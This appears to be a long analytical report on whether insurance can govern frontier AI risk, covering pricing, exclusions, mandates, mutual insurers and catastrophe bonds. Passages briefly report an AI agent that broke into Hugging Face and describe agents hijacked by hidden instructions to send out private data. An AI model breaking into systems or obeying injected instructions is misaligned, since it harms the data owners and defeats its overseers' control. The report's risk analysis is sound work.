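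Even if an insurer knew the success rate precisely, it would need a scenario model to estimate how likely an epidemic is. Such a model breaks the disaster into steps and assigns a probability to each. Here the steps are that an attacker gets useful help from the AI model, makes a pathogen and releases it. If each of these three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27. Trout and colleagues are still urging modelling firms to start work on AI catastrophe scenarios. They also expect that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse, which includes bioterrorism.

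Correlated losses raise the price further. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects ten, costing $100 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. If instead all the customers use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance of a defect that triggers every claim together, the expected loss is still $100 million, but a bad year costs $10 billion. The insurer must have that money available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, the capital costs $500 million a year, five times the expected loss.

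Trout and colleagues use an estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. For now, they advise insurers of ordinary businesses to exclude losses that start with a failure at one of these suppliers. This is sensible for those insurers, but it leaves the supplier's own policy as the main way to price the risk of a defective frontier model. With only a handful of suppliers, an insurer can't spread that risk across a large pool.

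Insurers may also know too little about the models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, and public benchmarks had become too easy to show differences between frontier models, which left the market to "price uncertainty rather than risk." Restricting public access to a dangerous model can therefore also deny access to the insurers who need to price its risk. An insurer could require access for its own testers as a condition of cover, but those testers would need the right skills.

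Monitoring has a similar weakness. Trout and colleagues want model suppliers and cloud companies to send insurers data on how policyholders use AI, including which safeguards they have switched on. This could work well when the policyholder is one of the supplier's customers, but if it is the supplier itself, much of the data would come from the company whose behaviour the insurer wants to check.

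### Why refusal matters more than price

The developer in the earlier example wants a $500 million limit, the most its insurers will pay. At a rate of 8% of the limit, the premium is $40 million a year. If better safeguards reduce the rate to 6%, the premium falls to $30 million. The developer will pay $8 million a year for those safeguards, because it saves $10 million, but the discount alone won't persuade it to pay $12 million.

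The developer may have other reasons to buy the more expensive safeguards, such as protecting its reputation and avoiding losses above its policy limit. But the insurer has no reason to offer a larger discount, because its own losses stop at $500 million. If a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.2%, it prevents $100 million of expected harm a year but saves the insurer only $500,000. An insurer that sets its prices perfectly would therefore offer a discount of about $500,000, which ignores the other 99.5% of the benefit.

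The sums are also small for a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), or about $184 million a day. At that rate, it takes in the full $40 million premium in a little over five hours and the $10 million discount in 78 minutes. The premium would be 0.11% of Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September, which thezvi puts at about $35 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

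Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so a discount might still matter to it. But the most important safeguards may delay a model's release as well as cost money. If a new model would bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue, each day of delay would cost the company about $18 million in sales, and the $10 million discount would cover about 13 hours of delay. A discount might persuade a developer to buy an extra filter or hire more testers, but it is unlikely to persuade one to hold back a profitable model for a month.

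Refusing cover altogether could be more powerful, because a developer can't get around it by paying more. CSIS gives the example of 2012, when the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports turn away ships that lack cover for spills and collisions, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iran's oil. The refusal worked because governments had stopped insurers from selling cover and ports enforced the need for it.

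A developer doesn't need proof of insurance to release a model in California, New York or Illinois. Its customers could demand that proof, as business customers routinely do with other suppliers. But CSIS reports that even very large companies accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from anyone else, because there are so few developers to choose from. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Customers that can't negotiate a better limit probably can't insist on a $500 million insurance policy either.

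A developer that is refused cover can also pay its own losses. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, about 260 times the $500 million limit in the example. Much of this money has other uses, since The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments for the next twelve months at $69.8 billion, but losing the policy would not threaten the company. Anthropic has already agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own resources.

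### The market in late 2026

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. According to CSIS, the customer and Munich Re agree on a target under its aiSure policy, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. This gives Munich Re a good reason to examine the model carefully. But the policy is designed for measurable failures in a particular task, such as screening mortgage applications, not for the release of a general-purpose model to millions of people.

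AIUC, a San Francisco start-up backed by the Lloyd's market, insures each customer for up to $50 million. One of its founders, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. The company combines insurance with its own standard, AIUC-1, and regular technical tests. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Testudo, another start-up with ties to Lloyd's, launched in January 2026 to insure medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI against lawsuits. A third, Armilla, offers up to $25 million in cover. It chooses the customers and sets the terms, while Lloyd's syndicates provide the capital.

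Frontier developers need far more than this. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says in Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in saying so, as do Kvist and the brokers at Marsh and Aon, because they all make money when companies buy more AI insurance.

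The developers have less to gain from advertising the shortage, but Anthropic describes it in similar terms. Its share-offering document, which IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* dates to 26 October 2026, warns investors about a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. The National Law Review also quotes a warning that Anthropic may be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, "or at all". Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from its shareholders, so the passages tend to dwell on the worst case, but this warning matches the limits that insurers actually offer.

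OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked into setting up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. A captive can make it easier to set money aside. It can also buy reinsurance from outside reinsurers, who might impose conditions, but without them the developer would be setting its own conditions.

Many businesses have older general liability or cyber policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls into this category. Insurers may have to pay for AI losses under these policies, even though they charged nothing for the risk and set no conditions on it. Such cover can also be uncertain. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer, CSIS reports, an analysis of the incident advised security chiefs to check how their policies define a "user". If the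 word means an employee or a contractor, the policy might not cover damage by an AI agent acting on its own.

Many insurers are responding with exclusions. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-year. State regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April, according to CSIS. However, insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG has one but says it has no current plans to use it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

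W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, has proposed an exclusion that would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Careful and reckless businesses would lose the same cover, so the exclusion would give neither a reason to improve. An exclusion affects safety only if the insurer offers to remove it in return for better safeguards.

The best map of who covers what is by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found four groups. Insurers openly cover some threats, such as a model whose accuracy declines over time. They leave others to the silent terms of older policies, and they exclude a third group. The last group falls outside ordinary private insurance, and it contains three quite different problems:

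- **Agents that are easy to hijack.** An agent may be able to read private data, take in untrusted text and send messages out. An attacker can then hide instructions in the text and have the agent send out the data. Leung and colleagues think such systems need better controls before anyone insures them.
- **Deliberate deception.** A company that lies about its use of AI can't expect an insurer to pay for the consequences. This is an old rule that happens to apply to AI.
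- **Dependence on a few models.** One failure could cause losses at thousands of companies together. Leung and colleagues consider this the only problem of the three that is really new.

Insurers could, for example, reduce the hijacking problem by refusing to cover any agent that has all three abilities. A customer could meet that condition by removing one of them. The benefit is clear even without decades of claims data. Dependence on a few models has no such remedy, because a business that uses a frontier model can't repair the model.

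Leung and colleagues worked from public materials, including advertising, rather than signed contracts. They call their count of openly covered threats an upper bound. A company that reads "covers hallucinations" on an insurer's website still has to check what its own policy would pay for.

### Voluntary insurance and the six powers

Measured against the six powers of a licensing regulator, insurance that a developer is free to refuse does poorly, with one partial exception.

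1. **Binding developers who do not consent.** Voluntary insurance can't do this. Only a law that makes cover compulsory could.
2. **Compelling information.** An insurer can ask for anything before it agrees to a policy, and a developer that gives false answers may lose its cover. But the insurer can't search the developer's offices. It also has no general duty to tell the government or the public what it learns, so it may quietly decline to cover a frightening model that the developer then releases.
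3. **Stopping an activity before harm.** An insurer can withhold cover from a new model before its release. It usually has to give weeks of notice to cancel a policy that has already begun. In both cases the developer can carry on without insurance.
4. **Imposing a sanction larger than the gain.** In the example, the worst the insurer can do is take away $500 million of protection. A successful frontier model could earn several times that in a year.
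5. **Preventing escape.** Brokers exist partly to find their clients a better deal. Marsh told leading insurers in a letter that it would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. If every insurer refused, a rich developer could still insure itself.
6. **Acting across borders.** This is the partial exception. A policy's conditions can apply wherever a developer trains its models, and a London syndicate can demand the same tests from a Californian company and a Chinese one.

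A Chinese developer may not need London insurers. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China already sells some cover for generative AI. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance, to speed up AI adoption. An insurer with that goal might set strict conditions to avoid losses, or very few so that more companies use AI.

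## Whether insurance makes policyholders safer

An insurer can't make a developer buy cover, but it might make those that do more careful. An uninsured developer already has some reason to take care, because a court could make it pay for the harm it causes. Insurance weakens that reason because the insurer will pay part of the damages, a problem known as moral hazard. The insurer may counteract this by inspecting the developer, requiring safeguards or charging more for recklessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where these measures prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. In such cases, insurance reduces harm below the level that liability alone would achieve.

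Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of having to pay $100 million in damages, and a $500,000 safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the company an average of $1 million a year, so the company buys it. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the safeguard saves the company nothing, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the insurer notices the safeguard and takes $1 million off the premium, that reason returns. But the discount only restores an incentive that the insurance itself removed. To make the company safer than liability alone would, an insurer has to correct some weakness in the company's incentives that existed before the policy.

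### The argument among insurance scholars

The best-known argument that insurance makes policyholders safer is *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. They compare insurers to regulators that set standards and monitor behaviour. Besides setting terms for individual customers, insurers sometimes write safety codes or pay for safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

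Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers have reason to prevent losses, even though nobody would buy fire insurance if nothing ever burned. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for each loss it prevents. Lower losses also let it charge less than its rivals.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). If an insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival that didn't pay for the improvement can benefit from it by offering the factory a cheaper policy the following year. They also argue that a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, shouldn't count as regulation by insurance, because it works by leaving the customer uninsured for that part. Trout thinks this underrates deductibles, since even small ones can change behaviour a good deal.

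Both sides of this debate agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often. Studies of car insurance support both positions. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong signs of moral hazard in American traffic deaths. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer.

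Trout's framework for predicting whether insurance will make policyholders safer has two steps. The first is to look for distortions that insurance could correct. A company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, or it may expect a government bailout. It may be in a race where caution puts it at a disadvantage, or its managers may ignore disasters that are unlikely to happen during their tenure. If there are no such distortions, insurance can only reduce safety or leave it unchanged.

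Whether insurers will work to make policyholders safer depends on the customer, the risk, the kind of insurer and how much insurers compete. For example, insurers take more trouble over one large policy than over many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest.

Trout expects insurance to help most when it covers catastrophes that harm people other than the policyholder's customers. Customers can punish the maker of a dangerous product by no longer buying it, even without an insurer's help, but the victims of an engineered epidemic can't.

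### A trillion-dollar harm and a $2 billion policy

Economists have studied the judgment-proof problem more than any other distortion. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion a year, well over its cost. But the developer has assets of $200 billion and can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss would fall by only $1 billion a year, less than the precaution costs, so it declines.

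Now give the developer a $2 billion policy, from an insurer that measures the risk perfectly and passes on the whole saving. The precaution cuts the insurer's expected payout from $20 million a year to $10 million. The developer's total benefit rises from $1 billion to $1.01 billion, and it still declines. Larger policies help only when they become enormous:

| Policy limit | Premium saved by taking the precaution | Developer's total benefit per year | Does it pay $2 billion for the precaution? |
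|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1 billion | No |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $1.01 billion | No |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $1.1 billion | No |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | It breaks even |
| $800 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover on the commercial market. Breaking even would take ten times as much, which would tie up almost a fifth of the roughly $1.1 trillion in spare capital backing all American property and liability insurance.

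Trout agrees that insurance's main role for large AI developers would not be to fix judgment-proofness, the inability to pay court-ordered damages. This contradicts Trout's earlier work. The test was whether a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt the company. In 2025, it clearly would not have bankrupted Google or Microsoft, but it might have bankrupted several start-ups. Anthropic was one of them then and now has enough cash to survive such a judgment.

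However, this test starts from what insurers could pay, and the harm could be far larger. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. No developer could pay the damages from an epidemic on that scale, and private insurance can do little to change that.

Compulsory insurance can have more effect on small companies than on large ones. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas made oil and gas producers insure against the environmental costs they might leave behind. About 6% of producers, mostly small ones that tended to have poor environmental records, left the industry almost immediately. Pollution fell sharply, but the largest fifth of producers changed little. Compulsory insurance for AI might likewise drive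 out a start-up with a dangerous model but have little effect on OpenAI or Google.

### What supporters have to rely on instead

If discounts can't make a large developer pay for the precaution, any safety benefit must come from elsewhere, possibly from insurers giving more attention to rare disasters than developers do. Founders of technology companies tend to be optimists, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. European rules, by contrast, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, which means preparing for a 1-in-200-year loss. This is useful, but the precaution in the example reduces the danger to exactly 1 in 200, and insurers have much less reason under these rules to study rarer losses.

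Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers judge rare accidents well. A 1981 study calculated that American nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The leading government study of the time had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' implied rate was much closer. However, insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, so these premiums may have reflected caution more than insight.

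Terrorism is the counterexample. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought of but are no better than anyone else at foreseeing the rest. Many people have already thought of an AI-assisted epidemic, so insurers would probably study it carefully if they had to cover it. But Trout expects them to exclude it whenever they are free to.

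Insurance could also slow developers down by making growth more expensive. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one can still charge more for a bigger business, and Trout argues that even such crude premiums would slow the race between developers. But the effect would be small. Even at 10% of the limit, a very high rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026.

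Funding shared safety research is a more promising role for insurers. A developer that pays for such research bears the whole cost while its rivals copy much of the result, so it has little reason to fund work for the others. An insurer that covered all of them would keep more of the benefit. If five developers each had the $2 billion policy from the example, research that halved the risk would save their insurer $50 million a year. That would pay for a good deal of work on testing and monitoring, though it wouldn't change the direction of the industry, since OpenAI alone spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024.

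Developers may fear one another's accidents, because a disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them. Each therefore has a reason to want its rivals supervised. An insurer could organise that supervision, as happened in the nuclear industry.

### Fuel tanks and factories

The clearest evidence that insurance can make customers safer comes from petrol stations. Underground fuel tanks corrode and leak into the water supply, and American owners must show they could pay for a clean-up. Many states set up public funds that covered the cost and charged owners of old and new tanks about the same. In the 1990s Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

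Michigan replaced its state fund for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks with private insurance. In a 2011 paper, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared it with neighbouring states that kept their funds, using fourteen years of records from individual sites. They found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years and avoiding more than $400 million in costs. Owners had closed or replaced their worst tanks before they leaked.

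The study compared insurance that charged for risk with a public fund that didn't. The result is strong and shows that careful pricing can remove moral hazard. But supporters need to show that an insured owner is safer than an uninsured one, and the study didn't test that because it didn't compare insurance with liability alone.

The leaks were also small, at about $130,000 each ($400 million spread over 3,000 leaks). Trout lists leaking storage tanks among the catastrophic pollution risks where insurance seems to work, but sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $100 million.

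Studies of pollution insurance in China are less encouraging. Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found evidence of moral hazard, with insured firms performing worse environmentally. Trout reads a 2023 study by Beibei Shi and colleagues as showing a weak improvement at best. He attributes this to the policies covering frequent, minor pollution, where insurance has less to correct. But the Michigan leaks were fairly minor too, so the difference may depend more on what an insurer can observe. An insurer can judge much of a tank's risk from its age and type, which an owner can't easily fake. It is much harder to observe how carefully a factory handles its waste every day, or how carefully a developer tests its models.

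### Nuclear inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, covers nuclear plants for harm to outsiders. It serves only the nuclear industry, employs permanent engineers and regularly inspects the plants. The engineers rate each site, and the rating can add a surcharge to the premium. The ratings correlate with reports by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so they evidently reflect real conditions at the plants.

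But the pool already insured plant operators in 1979, and its inspections did not prevent the most serious accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the inspections.

After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators realised that they were "hostages of each other". They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades each operator and relies mostly on embarrassment in front of peers. They also formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to insure their own losses. An operator must belong to INPO to buy the mutual's cover, and INPO's findings affect the premium. Serious incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit.

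They probably deserve some of the credit, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and there are no American plants outside INPO to compare with. Embarrassment was not always enough to make companies improve. When one company's management would not change, INPO gave the regulator damaging information about the company, and its chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This worked because the regulator could take away the company's licence. The most impressive example of private supervision linked to insurance therefore comes from an industry that the state already licensed.

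A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide damaging information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out in court. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

### Cyber insurance

Unlike reactors, which change slowly, the technology that cyber insurers deal with changes every year, and attackers adapt to each new defence. Customers used to fill in a questionnaire once a year, but many insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and warn them about weaknesses.

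Trout and colleagues think insurance makes policyholders safer, and they cite cyber insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims. Over eight years, the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios that averaged 29% below the market's. But an insurer can lower its loss ratio without preventing any attacks. If it collects $100 million and pays out $60 million, raising its premiums to $120 million reduces the ratio from 60% to 50%. It can also choose safer customers or exclude more kinds of loss. The difference in loss ratios shows that some cyber insurers are better at making money than others. Showing that they make customers safer would require comparing attacks on similar companies with and without the insurance.

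Insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, a cheap and effective measure that asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. But few required it while they were competing hard for customers. Ransomware attacks then surged in 2020 and 2021, causing heavy losses, and premiums jumped. Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could have made the surge less severe by agreeing on minimum requirements earlier. Insurers did eventually make their customers safer, but only after learning from those losses what to require, a delay that is tolerable for ransomware but would be much too long for an epidemic.

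Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers have struggled to judge how secure any particular company is, and that AI insurers are unlikely to set prices that reward safety. Trout accepts that pricing will be difficult but points out that insurers can demand specific safeguards without being able to price them, as they did with multi-factor authentication. This is a fair reply for known safeguards, but nobody has yet found an equally simple one that stops a frontier model from helping to make a weapon.

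### When lawyers are a better investment than safeguards

A liability insurer pays when a court finds its customer responsible or the customer settles. It doesn't pay for harm for which nobody can hold the customer responsible. If $1 million spent on lawyers would save the insurer $5 million in claims, and the same money spent on safeguards would save $3 million, the insurer saves more by hiring lawyers, even though this doesn't reduce the number of people hurt.

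Cyber insurance shows how insurance can make policyholders less safe. After a break-in, an insurer often supplies a lawyer, who hires technical investigators. Trout concedes to Schwarcz and Wolff that some of these lawyers have stopped the investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked, because a written account of its mistakes could help somebody sue it. This protects the company in court but makes it more likely to suffer the same attack again. Shauhin Talesh found a similar pattern in insurance against discrimination claims, where insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits.

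AI developers would face the same temptation. An internal test that reveals a dangerous ability is useful for safety, but its results would be among the first documents a victim's lawyer requested.

An insurer's temptation not to develop better safeguards is strongest under negligence law, where the victim must show that the developer took too little care. Courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. Once one developer adopts a better safeguard, all the others look negligent, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer not to develop it. The insurer would still want developers below the usual standard to meet it.

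Disclosure laws and liability without fault both make prevention more attractive. Disclosure laws reduce what companies can hide, and California's requirement to publish safety frameworks and model reports is a modest step in this direction. Liability without fault, which already applies to some dangerous activities, makes it pointless to argue about who was careful. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries on this basis in the 1910s. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over those years, so insurers' work doesn't explain the whole decline.

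### Why mutuals and specialists do better

Most of the success stories involve mutuals or insurers that serve a single industry. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can be good at reducing losses. A specialist can afford to employ engineers who understand the technology, as American Nuclear Insurers does. It also has fewer rivals that could take over customers it has made safer. Research on Swiss building insurance suggests that insurers with a local monopoly spend more on prevention than competing insurers.

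Another advantage of a mutual is that its customers own it, so money saved on claims comes back to them as lower premiums. They know the business, so they are harder to fool than an outside insurer, and each has a reason to complain when another is careless.

Claims records helped make anaesthesia safer. Malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, and in the following decade American insurers and anaesthetists began to pool confidential files on closed cases to find recurring mistakes. They used the findings to recommend safer practices, and doctors who adopted these paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment was part of the reason, though the claims files helped to show why it was needed.

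Trout would like frontier developers to form a mutual insurer, which could borrow engineers from its members and would answer to no single one of them. It would understand the models far better than a Lloyd's syndicate does, but all its owners would make money by releasing more powerful models soon. AI developers also compete for the same customers, unlike nuclear operators, which sell electricity in separate regions and gain little from running their reactors less safely than their neighbours do. A member that voted to delay a rival's model could therefore not easily prove that safety was its only motive.

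### Which precedents resemble frontier AI

Some of the best data on whether insurance makes policyholders safer come from fuel tanks and anaesthesia, but these cases are poor guides to catastrophic AI risk. Insurers could learn from thousands of leaks and a steady flow of malpractice claims, none of which destroyed the industry. Their experience is more relevant to everyday AI failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad financial advice.

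Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to frontier AI in how fast the technology changes, and it suggests that insurers can keep up when attacks are frequent enough to learn from. Nuclear power is closest in most other ways, since it has few operators, rare but terrible accidents and a shared reputation. But every nuclear operator needs a licence, and reactors change little over decades, so an inspector's knowledge stays useful.

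Trout and colleagues think the fast pace of AI is partly an advantage. They estimate that building a system, using it and learning from the results takes about eight months for AI agents and about fifty years for nuclear plants. They are probably right about common errors. For catastrophes, a short cycle helps only if the industry learns from near misses, such as the agent that broke into Hugging Face. A mutual could require its members to report these in detail. But each member would then have to give its closest competitors a full account of how it lost control of its model, and those competitors might later testify against it in court.

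## Losses too large for private insurers

A mutual insurer could run out of money even if it knew everything about its members' models. AI losses range from an AI agent's $20,000 mistake at a bank to an epidemic that costs trillions of dollars, and no single institution could pay for all of them.

### Three sizes of loss

Private insurers can pay for most accidents, including some very large ones. NotPetya, malware that spread through companies worldwide in 2017, cost insurers about $3 billion, and Trout notes that it did not destabilise the market for cyber cover. Trout and colleagues think that AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exhausting them. Their estimate is for the whole market, and a single developer can buy far less cover.

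Trout and colleagues put the most that private insurers could cover at roughly $50 billion. For larger losses, developers would have to pool their money, or the government would have to provide a backstop by promising to pay the excess. The September 11 attacks caused direct losses of about this size, $42 billion for destroyed property and $14 billion for the lives lost, in 2026 dollars. But their full cost was about $150 billion. Frightened consumers spent less, and insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear a similar freeze after an AI disaster.

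Nobody could pay for the largest losses. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than half of the country's annual output. There is no agreed threshold for such losses, but Congress has had to choose one for terrorism and caps payouts under the federal programme at $100 billion a year. Human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against it, but they hope that insuring smaller disasters with the same causes would help to prevent it.

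### Why selling more policies does not help

Insurers normally manage uncertainty by selling more policies. In the earlier example, where each policy had a 1% chance of a $10 million claim, the average cost per policy should be $100,000 a year. How far the real average strays from that figure depends on the number of policies and on how closely their claims are linked:

Typical error in the average = s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

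Here s is the typical error for a single policy (about $995,000), n is the number of policies, and r is the correlation between any two policies. The correlation is 0 if their claims are independent and 1 if they always arrive together.

With 10,000 independent policies, the typical error is about $10,000, a tenth of the expected cost, which an insurer can tolerate. If r is only 0.1, the typical error rises to about $315,000, more than three times the expected cost, and stays there even if the insurer sells a million policies. CSIS similarly argues that an insurer of businesses that all depend on one AI model has, in effect, one enormous customer.

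Spreading the risk across countries doesn't solve this either. An earthquake in Japan doesn't damage buildings in Florida, but businesses in both places use the same few AI models, so one faulty model could cause losses in both at once. Insurers also invest their premiums, partly in shares. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT came out. An AI disaster could therefore reduce the value of insurers' investments just as the claims arrived.

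### Two kinds of insurance mandate

A developer has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, so a government might have to require it to buy cover. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for governments to require such insurance, following the model of nuclear power. Trout compares a weak version of such a law with a stronger one.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
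|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | A wide variety of harms, many small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who can provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no captive with a single parent |

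Under the broad mandate, several insurers would probably compete. They would keep prices low to win customers and collect claims data, then wait to see what went wrong. The biggest developers would insure themselves through captive insurers. Where the law allowed it, insurers would almost certainly exclude losses from biological weapons and critical infrastructure failures. The mandate might help a business whose chatbot gives bad advice but would do very little about catastrophic risk.

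The narrow mandate has the opposite problem, because few insurers would want to sell the cover. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of it, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with typically 0.05% to 0.5% for ordinary cyber insurance. The major developers could afford a $2 billion policy at 6% to 10%, but Trout expects no cover to be available much beyond $500 million.

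A law that required $2 billion of cover immediately could therefore halt frontier development, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is less worried about a developer having to slow down because it can't afford its premium. He sees that as the system working. The two positions are compatible, because a high premium is evidence of how dangerous the developer's work is, while a lack of available cover may only mean that insurers dislike unfamiliar risks.

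The mutual that Trout favours could fill the gap. If five developers each bought a $2 billion policy at 8% of the limit, they would pay $800 million a year in total. One full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums, so the members would have to contribute substantial capital at the start or buy reinsurance. If they split a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million. The developer that caused the disaster would bear only a fifth of the insured loss, but the other four would have a financial incentive to monitor it. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), which Trout co-wrote, proposes that such a mutual enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research.

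If the developers couldn't agree, the government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool through which it forces insurers to offer the cover. Trout expects such a pool to cost more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses, and hopes the threat alone would persuade developers to cooperate.

However, forcing insurers to sell cover takes away much of their power to refuse it, which is their strongest influence over a rich developer. A pool that exists because nobody would insure these companies can't easily turn one away. The law would have to list the grounds for refusal, such as a failed containment test, and somebody would have to hear developers' appeals. The pool would then be doing much of the work of a licensing agency.

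### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds let investors outside the insurance industry take on part of a rare risk in return for a high yield. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for frontier developers.

The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells catastrophe bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happens before the bonds mature, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that part. Otherwise, they get all their money back.

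The essay calculates the coupon from the expected loss, L, and a multiple, m, that rewards investors for taking an uncertain risk:

Coupon = L + m × L

It estimates L at 2% a year for AI and m at 4 to 6, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%.

For example, a $400 million bond could cover court-ordered damages above $500 million. With m at 5, the coupon is 12%, or $48 million a year. If a court orders the developer to pay $700 million in the second year, the developer's insurers pay the first $500 million, the bond pays the remaining $200 million, and the investors eventually get the other $200 million of their principal back. If the court orders $100 billion instead, the investors lose all $400 million, and the bond covers 0.4% of the damages.

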